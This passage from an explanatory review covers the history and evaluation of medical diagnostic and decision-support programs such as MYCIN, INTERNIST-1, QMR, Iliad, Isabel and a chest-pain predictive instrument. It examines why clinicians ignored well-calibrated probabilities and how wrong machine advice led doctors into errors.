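| Swollen joint, which the disease doesn't explain | Import 3 | −10 |
| Total | | 9 |

INTERNIST-1 used the total of 9 only to compare the disease with its rivals, and it settled on the leading disease once that was at least 90 points ahead. Jaundice and bilirubin in the urine both earn points, even though they usually have the same cause, too much bilirubin in the blood. The same kind of double counting made the Leeds program overconfident. INTERNIST-1's successor for personal computers, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), kept the disease profiles and gave the doctor a ranked list of diseases.

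Only Iliad, from the University of Utah, gave its users probabilities. According to *The Iliad Program* (Warner, 1992), the system stored how often each finding occurred in patients with and without a disease, and how common the disease was in the clinic using the program. For a 33-year-old woman with long-standing breathlessness, it might start with a 22% chance of heart failure and a 15% chance of emphysema. After a few more questions and an examination, it put the chance of alpha-1 antitrypsin deficiency, a rare inherited disorder, above 95% and suggested a $40 blood test. Iliad also grouped related findings to limit double counting. For example, it counted blue skin and low arterial oxygen together as "hypoxemia".

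A doctor could compare Iliad's 95% with a threshold, but would have had to trust that the figure was well calibrated. Iliad's frequencies came from the medical literature, a patient database and experts' judgement. The experts then typed in combinations of findings and judged whether the program seemed over- or underconfident. The team also ran real cases through the program, but Warner does not report how often patients given a 95% probability of a disease turned out to have it.

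### Tests of the programs alone

Most early evaluations measured how well the program performed without a user. The best known is a blinded test of MYCIN, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979). A physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases of meningitis. MYCIN, five infectious disease specialists at Stanford, a research fellow, a resident (a doctor in specialist training) and a medical student each chose drugs for every case before anyone had identified the organism. The researchers added the treatment each patient had received. Eight specialists from elsewhere then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing that some came from a program.

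| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 0 |
| Best-rated Stanford specialist | 62.5% | 1 |
| Treatment the patients received | 57.5% | 0 |
| Average of the five specialists | 55.5% | – |
| Resident | 45% | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 3 |

MYCIN's lead over the best-rated specialist was 2 ratings out of 80, so the test is good evidence that MYCIN matched specialists but weak evidence that it beat them. The judges also disagreed with each other, so 65% may be close to the highest score anyone could get from such a panel. In one case, four judges chose penicillin, as MYCIN had, while the other four wanted a second drug as well and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

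MYCIN also recommended fewer drugs than the doctors who had treated the patients. Those doctors covered every treatable organism too, but they used two or three drugs in eight cases, six of which needed only one drug or none.

INTERNIST-1 did less well. Miller and colleagues tested it on 19 published cases from Massachusetts General Hospital, which contained 43 major diagnoses. INTERNIST-1 identified 25 of them, the hospital's doctors 28, and the experts who discussed the cases in print 35. The researchers had excluded every case with a major diagnosis missing from the program's knowledge base, which removed more than half of the 42 they considered. They concluded that INTERNIST-1 wasn't reliable enough for clinical use.

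By 1994 several such programs were on sale, and researchers compared four of them: DXplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR. Ten expert clinicians wrote up 105 difficult cases from real patients, and the researchers entered each case using the vocabulary supplied by the program's developer. The correct diagnosis was among the program's suggestions in 52 to 71% of cases, depending on the program, but only 19 to 37% of the suggestions were relevant. The programs also missed more than half of the diagnoses the experts had thought reasonable, but each suggested about two relevant diagnoses per case that the experts hadn't thought of.

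A list like that is useful only to someone who can pick out the good suggestions.

### What doctors did with the lists

*Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (Friedman, Elstein and Wolf, 1999) tested this at three American medical centres that had not helped to develop the programs. The 216 participants were split equally among experienced internists, senior residents and final-year medical students. Half used Iliad and half used QMR. After training, each person worked through 9 of 36 hard cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed their diagnoses in order, then used the program and wrote a new list.

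One person's data were lost, which left 1,935 consultations:

| | Correct diagnosis listed after | Correct diagnosis missing after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed before | 647 | 117 | 764 |
| Missing before | 232 | 939 | 1,171 |
| Total | 879 | 1,056 | 1,935 |

The share of lists with the correct diagnosis rose modestly, from 39.5% to 45.4%. This is a net change, because people gained the correct diagnosis in 12% of consultations and lost one they had already written down in 6%.

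The losses look worse as a share of the cases in which a loss was possible. People who started with the correct diagnosis lost it 15% of the time, and people who started without it gained it 20% of the time. If those rates stayed fixed, doctors who consulted the program would lose more correct diagnoses than they gained wherever they were already right in more than about 56% of cases. The rates would probably change, since people may be less likely to abandon a correct answer when the case is easy. Still, the net benefit depended on choosing cases that most people initially got wrong.

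The 117 losses aren't clear evidence of automation bias, because the totals don't show whether people replaced the correct diagnosis with one of the program's suggestions. People spent about 8 minutes on a case unaided and then about 22 more using the program, and someone who thinks about a hard case for another 22 minutes may change their mind anyway. The extra time could also explain gains, and the trial had no group that took a second look without a program.

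Students benefited most. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, a later trial of diagnostic support, reports that Friedman's residents and internists together improved from 46.4% to 50.8% with the program. The students must therefore have improved from about 26% to about 35%, which is still lower than the qualified doctors scored without the program.

QMR, which only ranked diseases, also helped more than Iliad, which gave probabilities. Friedman and colleagues scored the quality of each list, and the scores improved by 0.45 standard deviations with QMR and 0.20 with Iliad. The programs differed in many other ways, including their vocabularies and the diseases they covered. The result therefore doesn't show that probabilities are useless, but nothing in the trial suggests that the probabilities caused the improvement.

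How much the list helped depended heavily on what was in it. Berner, Maisiak and Cobbs (1999), in *Effects of a decision support system on physicians' diagnostic performance*, gave QMR to 108 physicians, mostly internists and family doctors. The written cases came in three sets of eight, which varied in difficulty and in how good QMR's information was likely to be. The physicians did significantly better on the easier cases and on those where QMR could offer better information. They were more likely to choose the correct diagnosis when QMR displayed it, even if it appeared among irrelevant suggestions.

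Berner and colleagues interpret this as the list reminding physicians of diseases they knew but hadn't thought of. That is plausible, and it fits the two extra diagnoses per case in the 1994 comparison. However, every physician had QMR, so some might have reached the same diagnosis without it.

### Isabel in four children's units

Isabel, a web-based program for paediatrics from the early 2000s, was meant to keep the reminders but avoid the long consultation. The doctor describes the child in ordinary words, and Isabel matches the description to textbook-like accounts of diseases. In the studies it showed ten suggestions, grouped by body system rather than by likelihood, and gave no probabilities.

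Ramnarayan, Roberts and colleagues (2006), in *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*, tested Isabel on written cases with 76 paediatricians and medical students. The most likely diagnosis was in 67.5% of their lists before they saw Isabel's suggestions and in 74.7% afterwards, and nobody dropped it from their list. A case took about 7 minutes in all, compared with 30 in Friedman's trial.

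The researchers were more interested in whether people had considered every diagnosis that two experts thought unsafe to leave out. In one case, the experts wanted doctors to consider meningitis or encephalitis in a child who might have had only a cold. One participant left both out, saw them among Isabel's suggestions and still didn't add them. Consultants, the most senior doctors, left out such a diagnosis in 5.1 of their 12 cases on average, compared with 4.4 for a group of junior doctors. The consultants tended to write short lists that included the most likely disease but not the dangerous alternatives. When the action threshold is low, even a 5% chance of meningitis can be reason enough to test for it.

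Isabel reduced the omissions only slightly, from an average of 5.5 cases per person to 5.0. It also doubled the number of irrelevant diagnoses on each list, from 0.7 to 1.4. In 44 of the 751 consultations, people deleted an important test from their plans after seeing the suggestions.

The same group then tested Isabel in four English hospital units that assess sick children. In *Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice* (Ramnarayan, Winrow and colleagues, 2006), 80 junior doctors could consult it whenever they were unsure about a patient. Over five months, the units saw 6,903 eligible children. The doctors tried to open Isabel 595 times and managed to log in 226 times, and the researchers obtained usable medical records for 104 of the patients.

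In 47 of the 104 cases, the doctors initially left out a diagnosis that the expert panel considered essential. After they consulted Isabel, the number fell to 34, including 5 cases in which Isabel had listed the missing diagnosis and the doctor had ignored it. Most of the improvement came from the more junior of the two grades, whose omissions fell from 28 cases to 17, while the registrars' fell from 19 to 17.

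The benefit is smaller if we score the doctors on the child's diagnosis at discharge, which Isabel led them to add in only 3 of the 104 cases. The main measure also favours the program, because adding diagnoses can never lower a doctor's score, and the average list grew from 2.2 to 3.2 diagnoses. The extra diagnoses did not lead to harmful tests or treatments. The study again had no control group, although Isabel had suggested every diagnosis the doctors added. Several researchers worked for the charity that ran Isabel or later held shares in the company that sold it.

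### The Greek Oracle

More than a decade before Isabel, two of QMR's developers tried to explain why doctors weren't using diagnostic programs. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (1990), Miller and Masarie put part of the blame on the builders, including themselves, for being too ambitious. They rejected the "Greek oracle" model, in which a doctor who is stuck hands the case over to the program, answers its questions and receives a diagnosis, and the doctor's own knowledge of the patient plays little part.

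INTERNIST-1 did work like this. The doctor entered findings from a list of about 3,550 permitted terms, and the program then chose the questions. Once it had settled on a diagnosis, it could not withdraw it when evidence contradicted it. MYCIN was similar in that doctors had to wait for the program to ask for a crucial fact, even when they could see that its current questions would not help.

Miller and Masarie's alternative, QMR, let doctors look up a single disease or compare two, as well as analyse a whole case. According to *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine*, the redesign put the user in control. Twenty years later, in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference*, Miller (2010) still held that such programs should assist the doctor's judgement and not replace it.

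The evidence gives some support to leaving the final decision to the doctor. A program whose suggestions are mostly irrelevant can't safely make the diagnosis itself, and the physicians in Berner's study could find the useful items on QMR's list. Leaving the decision to doctors prevents some of the program's errors, but they also reject some of its good advice. They discarded correct diagnoses in Friedman's trial and ignored essential ones in the Isabel studies.

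The Oracle argument is weaker as an explanation for why doctors didn't use the programs, because QMR gave doctors control and still didn't become a standard tool. Miller (1994) accepted in *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* that no single diagnostic system was widely used, but pointed out that many simpler ones were.

The practical obstacles were probably more important. MYCIN never entered routine use, and its builders explain in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* why they didn't try to introduce it. A doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers for as long as 30 minutes to an hour. Many of the answers were laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. Key staff were leaving, funding was hard to find and the builders had become more interested in new systems. Within five years MYCIN's advice was out of date because new antibiotics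 had appeared.

Their next program, ONCOCIN, helped cancer specialists follow chemotherapy plans. It took 5 to 7 minutes to use and replaced a form that the doctors would otherwise have filled in by hand. The clinic at Stanford did use it, at least on a limited scale.

Iliad had the same problem. Eight physicians in southern Utah volunteered to try it for a few weeks and found it interesting, but most thought entering data took too long for a busy practice. Warner's team simplified data entry and added a mode in which the doctor starts with a suspected diagnosis and Iliad prompts only for the findings needed to confirm or rule it out.

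Speed alone did not ensure that doctors could use Isabel. Doctors in the four units spent a median of 1 minute 38 seconds on its advice, but most attempts to open it failed because of missing passwords, slow connections or a shortage of computers. At the unit with the most computers for its workload, 50 of 87 attempts led to a complete consultation, compared with 30 of 338 at the busiest unit. Some attempts failed because the study required doctors to enter their own plans before they could see any suggestions.

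Even a fast program connected to the patient's record will miss many of the cases in which it could help if it waits for the doctor to open it, because the doctor may see no reason to. MYCIN's builders had data showing that doctors chose antibiotics badly, but most physicians seemed satisfied with how they chose them. Participants in the first Isabel study left out important diagnoses slightly more often in easy cases than in hard ones. In the four hospital units, doctors' ratings of how useful Isabel had been for a patient correlated only weakly (0.28) with how much their diagnoses had improved.

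Ramnarayan and colleagues therefore suggest that it might be better for doctors to use such a program for every patient. That would reach doctors who don't know they need help. It would also give many more suggestions to doctors who are already right, and in Friedman's trial, people who started with the correct diagnosis dropped it about one time in seven.

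## Why do clinicians set aside probabilities that are better than their own?

Few doctors managed to open Isabel, and most districts that tried the Leeds program gave it up, partly because both took time. But doctors have also ignored probabilities that took less than a minute to work out, and some that a machine had already printed for them. Sometimes ignoring them was a mistake, but in other cases the probability could not have improved the decision or was no better than the doctor's own judgment.

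### Experts against formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which asked whether experts or formulas make better predictions about people. An expert weighs the facts by judgement, while a formula combines them in a fixed way, such as by adding up points. Meehl found about 20 comparisons, on questions such as whether a prisoner would break parole. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

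In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) analysed 136 psychology and medicine comparisons between experts and formulas. The formulas were clearly more accurate in nearly half, the experts in 8, and the two were roughly equal in the rest. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) had already suggested that the 8 exceptions came from chance and from experts having information the formulas lacked.

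In the studies where experts and formulas tied, an expert who ignored the formula would have lost little accuracy. The studies also compared experts working alone with formulas working alone, so they can't show what happens when an expert sees the formula's answer before deciding.

Doctors often object that a frequency describes a group, while they have to treat one patient. Grove and Meehl reply with the example of a prisoner who must play Russian roulette and can choose between a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers and a revolver with five. The prisoner will pull the trigger only once, but the frequencies are still the best guide to which gun to pick.

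### A probability for chest pain

In the early 1980s, American hospitals admitted about 1.5 million people a year to coronary care units for suspected acute cardiac ischaemia. This is a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle, and it includes heart attacks. About half of these patients did not have it. Pozen, D'Agostino and colleagues (1984) developed a "predictive instrument" to help emergency doctors avoid these unnecessary admissions. It used four facts from the patient's history and three from the electrocardiogram, gave each a weight on the log-odds scale, added the weights, and converted the total into a probability of ischaemia.

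Pozen and colleagues tried it on 2,320 patients in six New England hospitals. A research assistant worked out the probability on a programmable calculator and gave it to the doctor. Admissions to coronary care fell by 30% among patients without ischaemia. The researchers estimated that American hospitals could avoid 250,000 needless admissions a year.

Corey and Merenstein (1987), in *Applying the Acute Ischemic Heart Disease Predictive Instrument*, tested whether doctors would use the instrument without a research assistant to do the work. At a 250-bed community hospital in Pittsburgh, they replaced the calculator with a paper worksheet that took 30 to 60 seconds. During a randomised trial, staff enrolled 58 of 462 eligible patients. The researchers then dropped the consent forms, left the worksheets in a convenient dispenser and told doctors to use them when they wished. Doctors used them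 for 2 of the next 71 eligible patients.

Corey and Merenstein interviewed the six doctors who had used the instrument most. All six said they learned nothing new from the probability, and none wanted to keep using the instrument. Only one said the time it took was a problem.

Results at the doctors' own hospital had given them little reason to disagree with the instrument, whose probabilities matched the observed frequencies well. In the intermediate care unit, which took less worrying cases, the share of admissions for suspected ischaemia that proved mistaken fell from 71% to zero, but that result came from only 16 patients. In the coronary care unit, the share rose from 18% to 45% in an equally small group, and the change across all monitored beds could easily have been due to chance.

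The New England trial was much larger, but its benefit would also have been hard for any one doctor to notice. Corey and Merenstein calculate that a 30% cut in needless admissions means one changed decision for every 16 patients with chest pain. A doctor who judges an aid by the cases they remember could use it for weeks without being impressed.

The next version of the instrument required no effort at all, because the electrocardiograph calculated the probability and printed it above the trace. Selker and colleagues (1998), in *Use of the acute cardiac ischemia time-insensitive predictive instrument (ACI-TIPI)*, tested it on 10,689 patients in ten emergency departments, which switched the printing on and off in alternate months. The clearest change was among patients whom residents saw without supervision:

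| Where unsupervised residents sent patients | Without the probability | With the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary care unit | 14% | 10% |
| Bed with heart monitoring | 39% | 31% |
| Home | 45% | 56% |

Doctors still admitted 96% of patients with a heart attack or unstable angina to a suitable unit, so the extra discharges do not seem to have included more patients who needed a bed. Residents probably had more to learn from the machine's probability than senior doctors did. Senior doctors may also have had something to learn from it but chosen not to.

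Printing the number did not guarantee that doctors used it. *Triage and Diagnosis of Chest Pain in Rural Hospitals* (Westfall, Van Vorst and colleagues, 2006) repeated the trial with 1,861 patients in rural Colorado and found no significant change in diagnosis or in where patients went. The machines printed the probability on a separate copy of the electrocardiogram, which some doctors never saw, and staff sometimes bypassed the software. The doctors also faced a different decision from those in the earlier trial. Their hospitals had no cardiologists, so they had to decide whether to send a patient to a larger hospital 50 to 180 miles away. They already transferred only about 11% of the patients without ischaemia, so there were few needless transfers to prevent.

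Another team developed a protocol for predicting heart attacks. *A Computer Protocol to Predict Myocardial Infarction in Emergency Department Patients* (1988) reports that coronary care decisions based on the protocol would have been as effective as the doctors' own, and cheaper. The paper does not establish whether doctors would do better with the protocol's advice.

Lee, Pearson and Johnson (1995) gave doctors at an urban teaching hospital risk estimates and recommendations for patients with chest pain, using only flowsheets and stickers. The study covered 1,921 patients and alternated periods with and without this information. Doctors admitted 52% of patients when they had the estimates and 51% when they didn't, and they sent 10% to coronary care in both cases. Treatment was also the same in both periods for low-risk patients, who had the most to gain from a reassuring estimate. Lee and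 colleagues concluded that providing the information without human contact had not affected care.

### Survival estimates for the seriously ill

The best-known failure of this kind concerns prognosis rather than diagnosis. *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Connors, Dawson and colleagues, 1995) reports the SUPPORT trial, which enrolled 4,804 patients with life-threatening illnesses at five American teaching hospitals. The researchers randomly assigned groups of doctors, by specialty, to usual care or an intervention. Doctors in the intervention group received estimates of each patient's chance of surviving to every day of the next six months, along with forecasts of disability and the outcome of resuscitation. As part of the intervention, a trained nurse also talked to patients, families and staff about what the patients wanted.

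None of the five outcomes the researchers hoped to improve changed detectably. Doctors did not write do-not-resuscitate orders more often or sooner, and patients spent about as long in intensive care, on a ventilator or in a coma before they died. In the intervention group, 40% of patients discussed resuscitation with their doctor, compared with 37% in the control group.

Late delivery doesn't explain much of this. According to *Description of the SUPPORT Intervention*, 83% of the prognostic reports reached the medical team on time, on the third day. In *Rethinking Fundamental Assumptions*, Lynn, Arkes and colleagues (2000) also doubt that modest changes to the design would have made much difference.

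SUPPORT is a poor example of doctors ignoring a number better than their own, because the model's probabilities were hardly better. Knaus, Harrell and colleagues (1995) found in *The SUPPORT Prognostic Model* that the model and the doctors ranked patients by their chance of survival equally well, and that the model was only slightly better calibrated. The model's AUC was 0.78. Adding the doctors' estimates raised it to 0.82, so the model and the estimates each contained some information that the other lacked. A doctor who could combine the two correctly would have gained a little, but doctors who thought the report was about what they expected were usually right.

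Zhong and Lynn (1999), in a commentary on *Some Elements of Prognosis in Terminal Cancer*, looked at 1,757 SUPPORT patients with advanced cancer. On average, the doctors' and the model's estimates both almost matched actual survival. When a doctor and the model differed substantially, the doctor was as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic.

Zhong and Lynn suspect that the "usual course of care" had more influence than any information. For example, whether patients died in hospital or elsewhere depended strongly on how many hospital beds were available locally. If they're right, even a much more accurate model would have changed little, because neither the doctors' beliefs nor the patients' wishes controlled what happened.

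### A rule for scanning head injuries

A bedside decision rule specifies what to do, so doctors don't have to decide how to act on a probability. The Canadian CT Head Rule lists seven findings to check for after a minor head injury, such as repeated vomiting or being over 65. Under the rule, a patient should have a computed tomography (CT) scan if any of these is present and doesn't need one otherwise.

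*A prospective cluster-randomized trial to implement the Canadian CT Head Rule* (Stiell, Clement and colleagues, 2010) compared six Canadian emergency departments that introduced the rule with six that did not, using 4,531 patients seen before and after the change. Doctors at the six departments with the rule agreed as a group to follow it and could attend an hour of teaching. They had to tick the rule's criteria, or give a reason for overriding it, before radiology would perform a scan.

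The share of patients scanned rose from 62.8% to 76.2% in the departments with the rule and from 67.5% to 74.1% in the others. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

Doctors ordered 141 scans after the rule had come out negative, but these overrides can't fully explain the rise. Without those scans, doctors would still have scanned 67% of patients, more than before the rule was introduced. Another 257 scans went ahead without a completed form, so the real number of overrides may have been higher. Some doctors also misread the rule while trying to follow it. They often classed an ordinary fall or collision as a "dangerous mechanism", which made the rule recommend a scan.

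The six departments also had less room to improve than the researchers had expected. The researchers had planned the trial for departments that scanned 80% of patients. An earlier study had suggested that perfect use of the rule would mean scanning 62.4%, and these departments were already scanning 62.8%. Stiell and colleagues suggest that part of the increase may have come from doctors scanning patients they would previously have been wrong to leave out.

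The same researchers introduced a similar rule for neck injuries at the same hospitals, using nearly the same methods at about the same time, and imaging fell. Doctors who resist decision rules in general would presumably have resisted both, so the different result must have come from something about head injuries or access to CT scanners.

### When ignoring the number is right

Sometimes no result an aid can give would cross the doctor's action threshold. Corey and Merenstein's worksheet could not give a result below 4%. Under the threshold formula, a doctor who thinks a missed heart attack is more than 24 times as bad as a needless admission has a threshold below 4%, and would admit the patient whatever the worksheet showed. Few doctors were that cautious. In the hospitals with large coronary care units in Selker's trial, doctors sent home 49% of the patients without ischaemia even without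 a printed probability.

A similar point applies to SUPPORT. Zhong and Lynn note that cancer patients became much more likely to prefer comfort care once they accepted that they had even a 10% chance of dying within six months. If a patient has already accepted this, learning that the chance is 60% rather than 40% may not change their decision.

However, a number that a doctor calls useless may still have changed what the doctor did. *How did the acute ischemic heart disease predictive instrument* (1988) contrasts two explanations for the 30% fall in needless admissions. The instrument may have lowered estimates that were too high, or it may have supported low estimates that were already correct and made doctors more willing to act on them. If it mostly gave doctors confidence, it could have been useful to the six in Pittsburgh even if they were right that it told them nothing new.

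Doctors can also know something decisive that the formula leaves out. Meehl's example was a formula that gives a man a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a particular night. If we learn that he has just broken his leg, we should ignore the formula. Medical formulas use only a few findings, so cases like this are bound to occur.

The cases in which a formula is wrong are hard to recognise. Suppose a formula gives the right yes-or-no answer in 80 of 100 cases, and a doctor overrides it in 20. If the doctor picks those 20 no better than chance, on average 16 of the overridden answers would have been right, and accuracy would fall from 80% to 68%. When the two kinds of error are equally bad, overriding helps only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases the doctor picks. The doctor therefore has to find patients for whom the formula fails more than two and a half times as often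 as usual.

Experts tend to override formulas too often. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989), in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, reviewed studies in which experts saw a formula's conclusion and could depart from it. The experts found too many exceptions, so more of their corrections were wrong than right. To justify an override, an expert needs a fact with a large and well-understood effect, such as a broken leg, rather than a feeling that the patient is unusual.

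Doctors who could read an electrocardiogram were right to disregard the heart instrument's probability in at least one kind of case. The instrument could give the same probability to a patient whose electrocardiogram showed a heart attack and to one with an old right bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction that is often harmless.

### When it is a mistake

The doctors who noticed this flaw corrected for it, but Corey and Merenstein write that the instrument also lost credibility in later cases, once a doctor had seen such an obvious error. The flaw was a good reason to distrust the instrument when the patient had a bundle branch block, but a much weaker reason to distrust it for other patients.

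Psychologists call this reaction algorithm aversion. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do. Some participants first saw a statistical model's forecasts and errors. Participants then chose whether to stake their bonus on the model or on a human forecaster, often themselves. Those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human.

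These participants weren't doctors, and the evidence from Pittsburgh comes from interviews with six people, so it isn't clear how often this explains why clinicians don't use decision aids. Corey and Merenstein's paper appeared with a commentary by Stephen Gehlbach, a physician, who argued that every diagnostic method is sometimes wrong and that doctors don't discard blood tests for that reason. He suspected that doctors really objected to decision aids because the aids compete with their own thinking, which a new scanner doesn't do.

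Doctors may also fear that using an aid will make them look less competent. In *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid*, Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2007) asked people to read about a consultation and rate the doctor, who used a computer aid in some versions and no aid in others. The participants were students playing the part of patients, 74 real patients in a clinic's waiting room, and 131 medical students. All three groups rated the doctor who used no aid highest for diagnostic ability.

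Doctors seem to worry about being judged for wrong predictions. In *Attitude and Self Reported Practice Regarding Prognostication* (1998), a national survey of American internists, about nine in ten thought they should avoid being too specific about a patient's prognosis, and about half expected patients to lose confidence in them if a prediction turned out wrong.

It's less clear that these worries stop doctors from using aids. Arkes and colleagues measured what observers thought of a doctor in a written story, not what doctors did. A doctor in Pittsburgh could fill in the worksheet away from the patient, and in Selker's trial the number was on a printout that the doctor had to read anyway, so patients would rarely have known about the aid. Concern about colleagues' opinions, or the doctor's own pride, could still have discouraged its use.

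Fear of missing a case is harder to classify. Gehlbach points out that doctors worry much more about missing a disease than about treating one that isn't there, while most decision aids recommend doing less. An emergency physician expressed this worry in *Predictive Instrument to Improve Coronary-Care-Unit Admission Practices* (1984), an exchange of letters about the New England trial. The rate of missed diagnoses was 2.5% without the instrument and 3.3% with it. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial was too small to rule out a real increase.

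If the fear reflects how bad a missed heart attack is, a doctor can reasonably account for it by setting a low threshold. But it is a mistake to hold the aid to a standard that unaided doctors don't meet. Doctors were already missing 2.5% without the aid.

The 141 head scans that doctors ordered against the rule look like a clearer error, at least by the rule's own standard. The rule identified all 88 clinically important brain injuries among patients with usable forms, so those 141 scans seem to have found no important injuries. With a sample of 141, the true rate of important injuries in such patients could still be as high as about 2%. Some doctors also rejected the rule's standard. They wanted to record even trivial injuries, which the rule is designed to leave out, so they could not decide whether to scan from a negative result alone.

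Gehlbach describes an older example of needless imaging. Cummins found in 1980 that almost 80% of skull X-rays were for patients who had none of the findings on a well-publicised list. The junior doctors who ordered them said they disagreed with the list, that patients or colleagues expected an X-ray, or that it was routine. They did not cite fear of lawsuits.

Workload was a serious obstacle for programs that needed half an hour of typing, but it can't be the main reason doctors ignored a worksheet that took under a minute or a number on a printout. With the head rule, the slow part was following the advice. Doctors told Stiell and colleagues that in a crowded department it seemed quicker to scan patients and send them home than to examine and observe them. A doctor may therefore believe the rule completely and still order the scan. That choice makes sense for the doctor and perhaps for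 the people in the waiting room, but it exposes the patient to radiation with almost no chance of benefit.

### What keeps an aid in use

Researchers have recently focused mostly on asking health workers what would make them trust an aid. Tun, Abdul Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers*, reviewed 27 studies published between 2021 and 2024. Health workers wanted to understand how a system reached its output, to be trained to use it, and to see that it was accurate and had been validated in settings like theirs. They also wanted it to fit into their normal work and to keep the final decision themselves. Opaque algorithms, poor training and ethical concerns, including who would be liable for an error, made them more wary.

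These are reasonable requests, but the review can't establish that meeting them leads to lasting use. Sixteen of the 27 studies were purely qualitative, and most of the rest relied at least partly on surveys or interviews. Doctors' statements about an aid have been a poor guide to how they use it. The Canadian doctors agreed to follow the head rule, but even the departments that had helped to develop or test it scanned more patients afterwards. The heart instrument was simple and well calibrated, and its developers had tested it in six hospitals, but doctors in Pittsburgh stopped using it almost at once.

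The trials suggest that practical support matters more than these surveys imply. The heart instrument changed decisions when a research assistant handed the doctor the result and when the electrocardiograph printed it. It failed when doctors had to fetch a form or when the number was on a page they didn't look at. Use also depended on having someone there to keep it going, as with the Leeds program, and in Pittsburgh use fell once the researchers became less involved. But showing doctors the number was not enough in Lee's trial or in SUPPORT. And when a system interrupts doctors to make sure they see the number, they can learn to dismiss it.

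Some experimental evidence supports the wish for control as an explanation. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let some participants adjust an imperfect algorithm's forecasts, in some cases by only a few points. Those participants were much more willing to use the algorithm than people who had to accept its forecasts unchanged. They also made better forecasts, because the small adjustments reduced accuracy less than ignoring the algorithm would have.

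## When do clinicians follow a machine that is wrong?

Doctors who accept a wrong probability can do worse than they would with no machine, as experiments with mammograms and with cases of respiratory failure have found. If they ignore a good probability, they only lose the help it could have given. The size of the harm from wrong advice is harder to determine, because many experiments compare good advice with bad advice and have no group of doctors working without any.

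### False alarms and missed findings

A doctor makes an error of commission by prescribing blood thinners because an electrocardiograph wrongly printed "atrial fibrillation", an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to a stroke. A radiologist makes an error of omission by reporting a mammogram as normal because the software didn't mark a tumour.

We can't attribute either error to the machine without a control condition, because machines often fail on cases that are hard for people too, such as a faint tumour. In the control condition, either the same doctors on another occasion or a randomly chosen group of other doctors read the same cases without the aid. People dropped a correct diagnosis in 6% of consultations in Friedman's trial of Iliad and QMR, but the trial had no control condition, so we can't tell whether the aids were the cause.

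Here is an invented example. An aid is right in 90% of cases. Doctors working alone are right in 75%, both where the aid is right and where it is wrong. With the aid, they are right in 92% of the cases where it is right and in 50% of the others. For 1,000 cases, the numbers of correct diagnoses are:

| | Aid right (900 cases) | Aid wrong (100 cases) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid alone | 900 | 0 | 900 (90%) |
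| Doctors alone | 675 | 75 | 750 (75%) |
| Doctors with the aid | 828 | 50 | 878 (87.8%) |

The aid greatly improves the doctors' overall accuracy, although they still score below the aid alone. But in the 100 cases where the aid is wrong, they get 50 right with it instead of 75 without it, and those are the only cases in which checking the machine can do any good. The totals don't show this loss. If the doctors' accuracy stayed the same both when the aid is right and when it is wrong, the aid would have to be wrong in more than 40% of cases before their overall accuracy fell below 75%.

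An experiment that left out the unaided doctors would show 92% accuracy with correct advice and 50% with wrong advice, a gap of 42 points. Only 25 of those points are the harm from wrong advice, and the other 17 are the benefit of correct advice.

### Computer-read electrocardiograms

Electrocardiographs have printed their own interpretations for decades. In *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error*, Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003) had 30 internal medicine residents read 18 electrocardiograms, some with the printed interpretation and some without. When the interpretation was correct, it raised the residents' accuracy from 53% to 68%. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell from 57% to 48%, a drop that could be due to chance.

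The clearer result was that residents gave the same wrong answer as the machine 68% of the time when they could see its interpretation and 35% of the time when they couldn't. So about half of the 68% agreement would have happened anyway, but without the control, all of it would have looked like deference to the machine.

*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* cites this experiment as an example of clinicians who accept a machine's guidance and stop looking for evidence to confirm it. That may be what happened, but Tsai and colleagues measured the residents' answers, not how they looked for evidence.

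Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, describe a later experiment by Bond and colleagues (2018) with 15 cardiology fellows and 15 other physicians. Half of the single automated diagnoses they saw were wrong. When the diagnosis was wrong, accuracy fell from 85% to 42% among the fellows and from 86% to 27% among the others. These drops look much worse than Tsai's, but the starting figures are probably scores with a correct automated diagnosis, since the non-cardiologists would be unlikely to read electrocardiograms better than the cardiologists without help. If so, the drops combine the effect of losing correct advice with the effect of receiving wrong advice.

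### Marks on mammograms

Long before the current generation of AI, breast screening programmes used software that marks suspicious patches. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography*, tested what happens when such software fails. Twenty film readers looked at 60 sets of mammograms with the software's marks, and another 19 looked at the same sets without them. Thirty of the sets showed cancer, and the researchers had picked them so that the software's output was wrong for half.

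Readers who saw the software's marks caught significantly fewer cancers than unaided readers, and the difference was greatest for cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly. However, the researchers added the unaided group afterwards to make sense of the first results and did not assign readers at random, so the unaided readers may have been more skilled.

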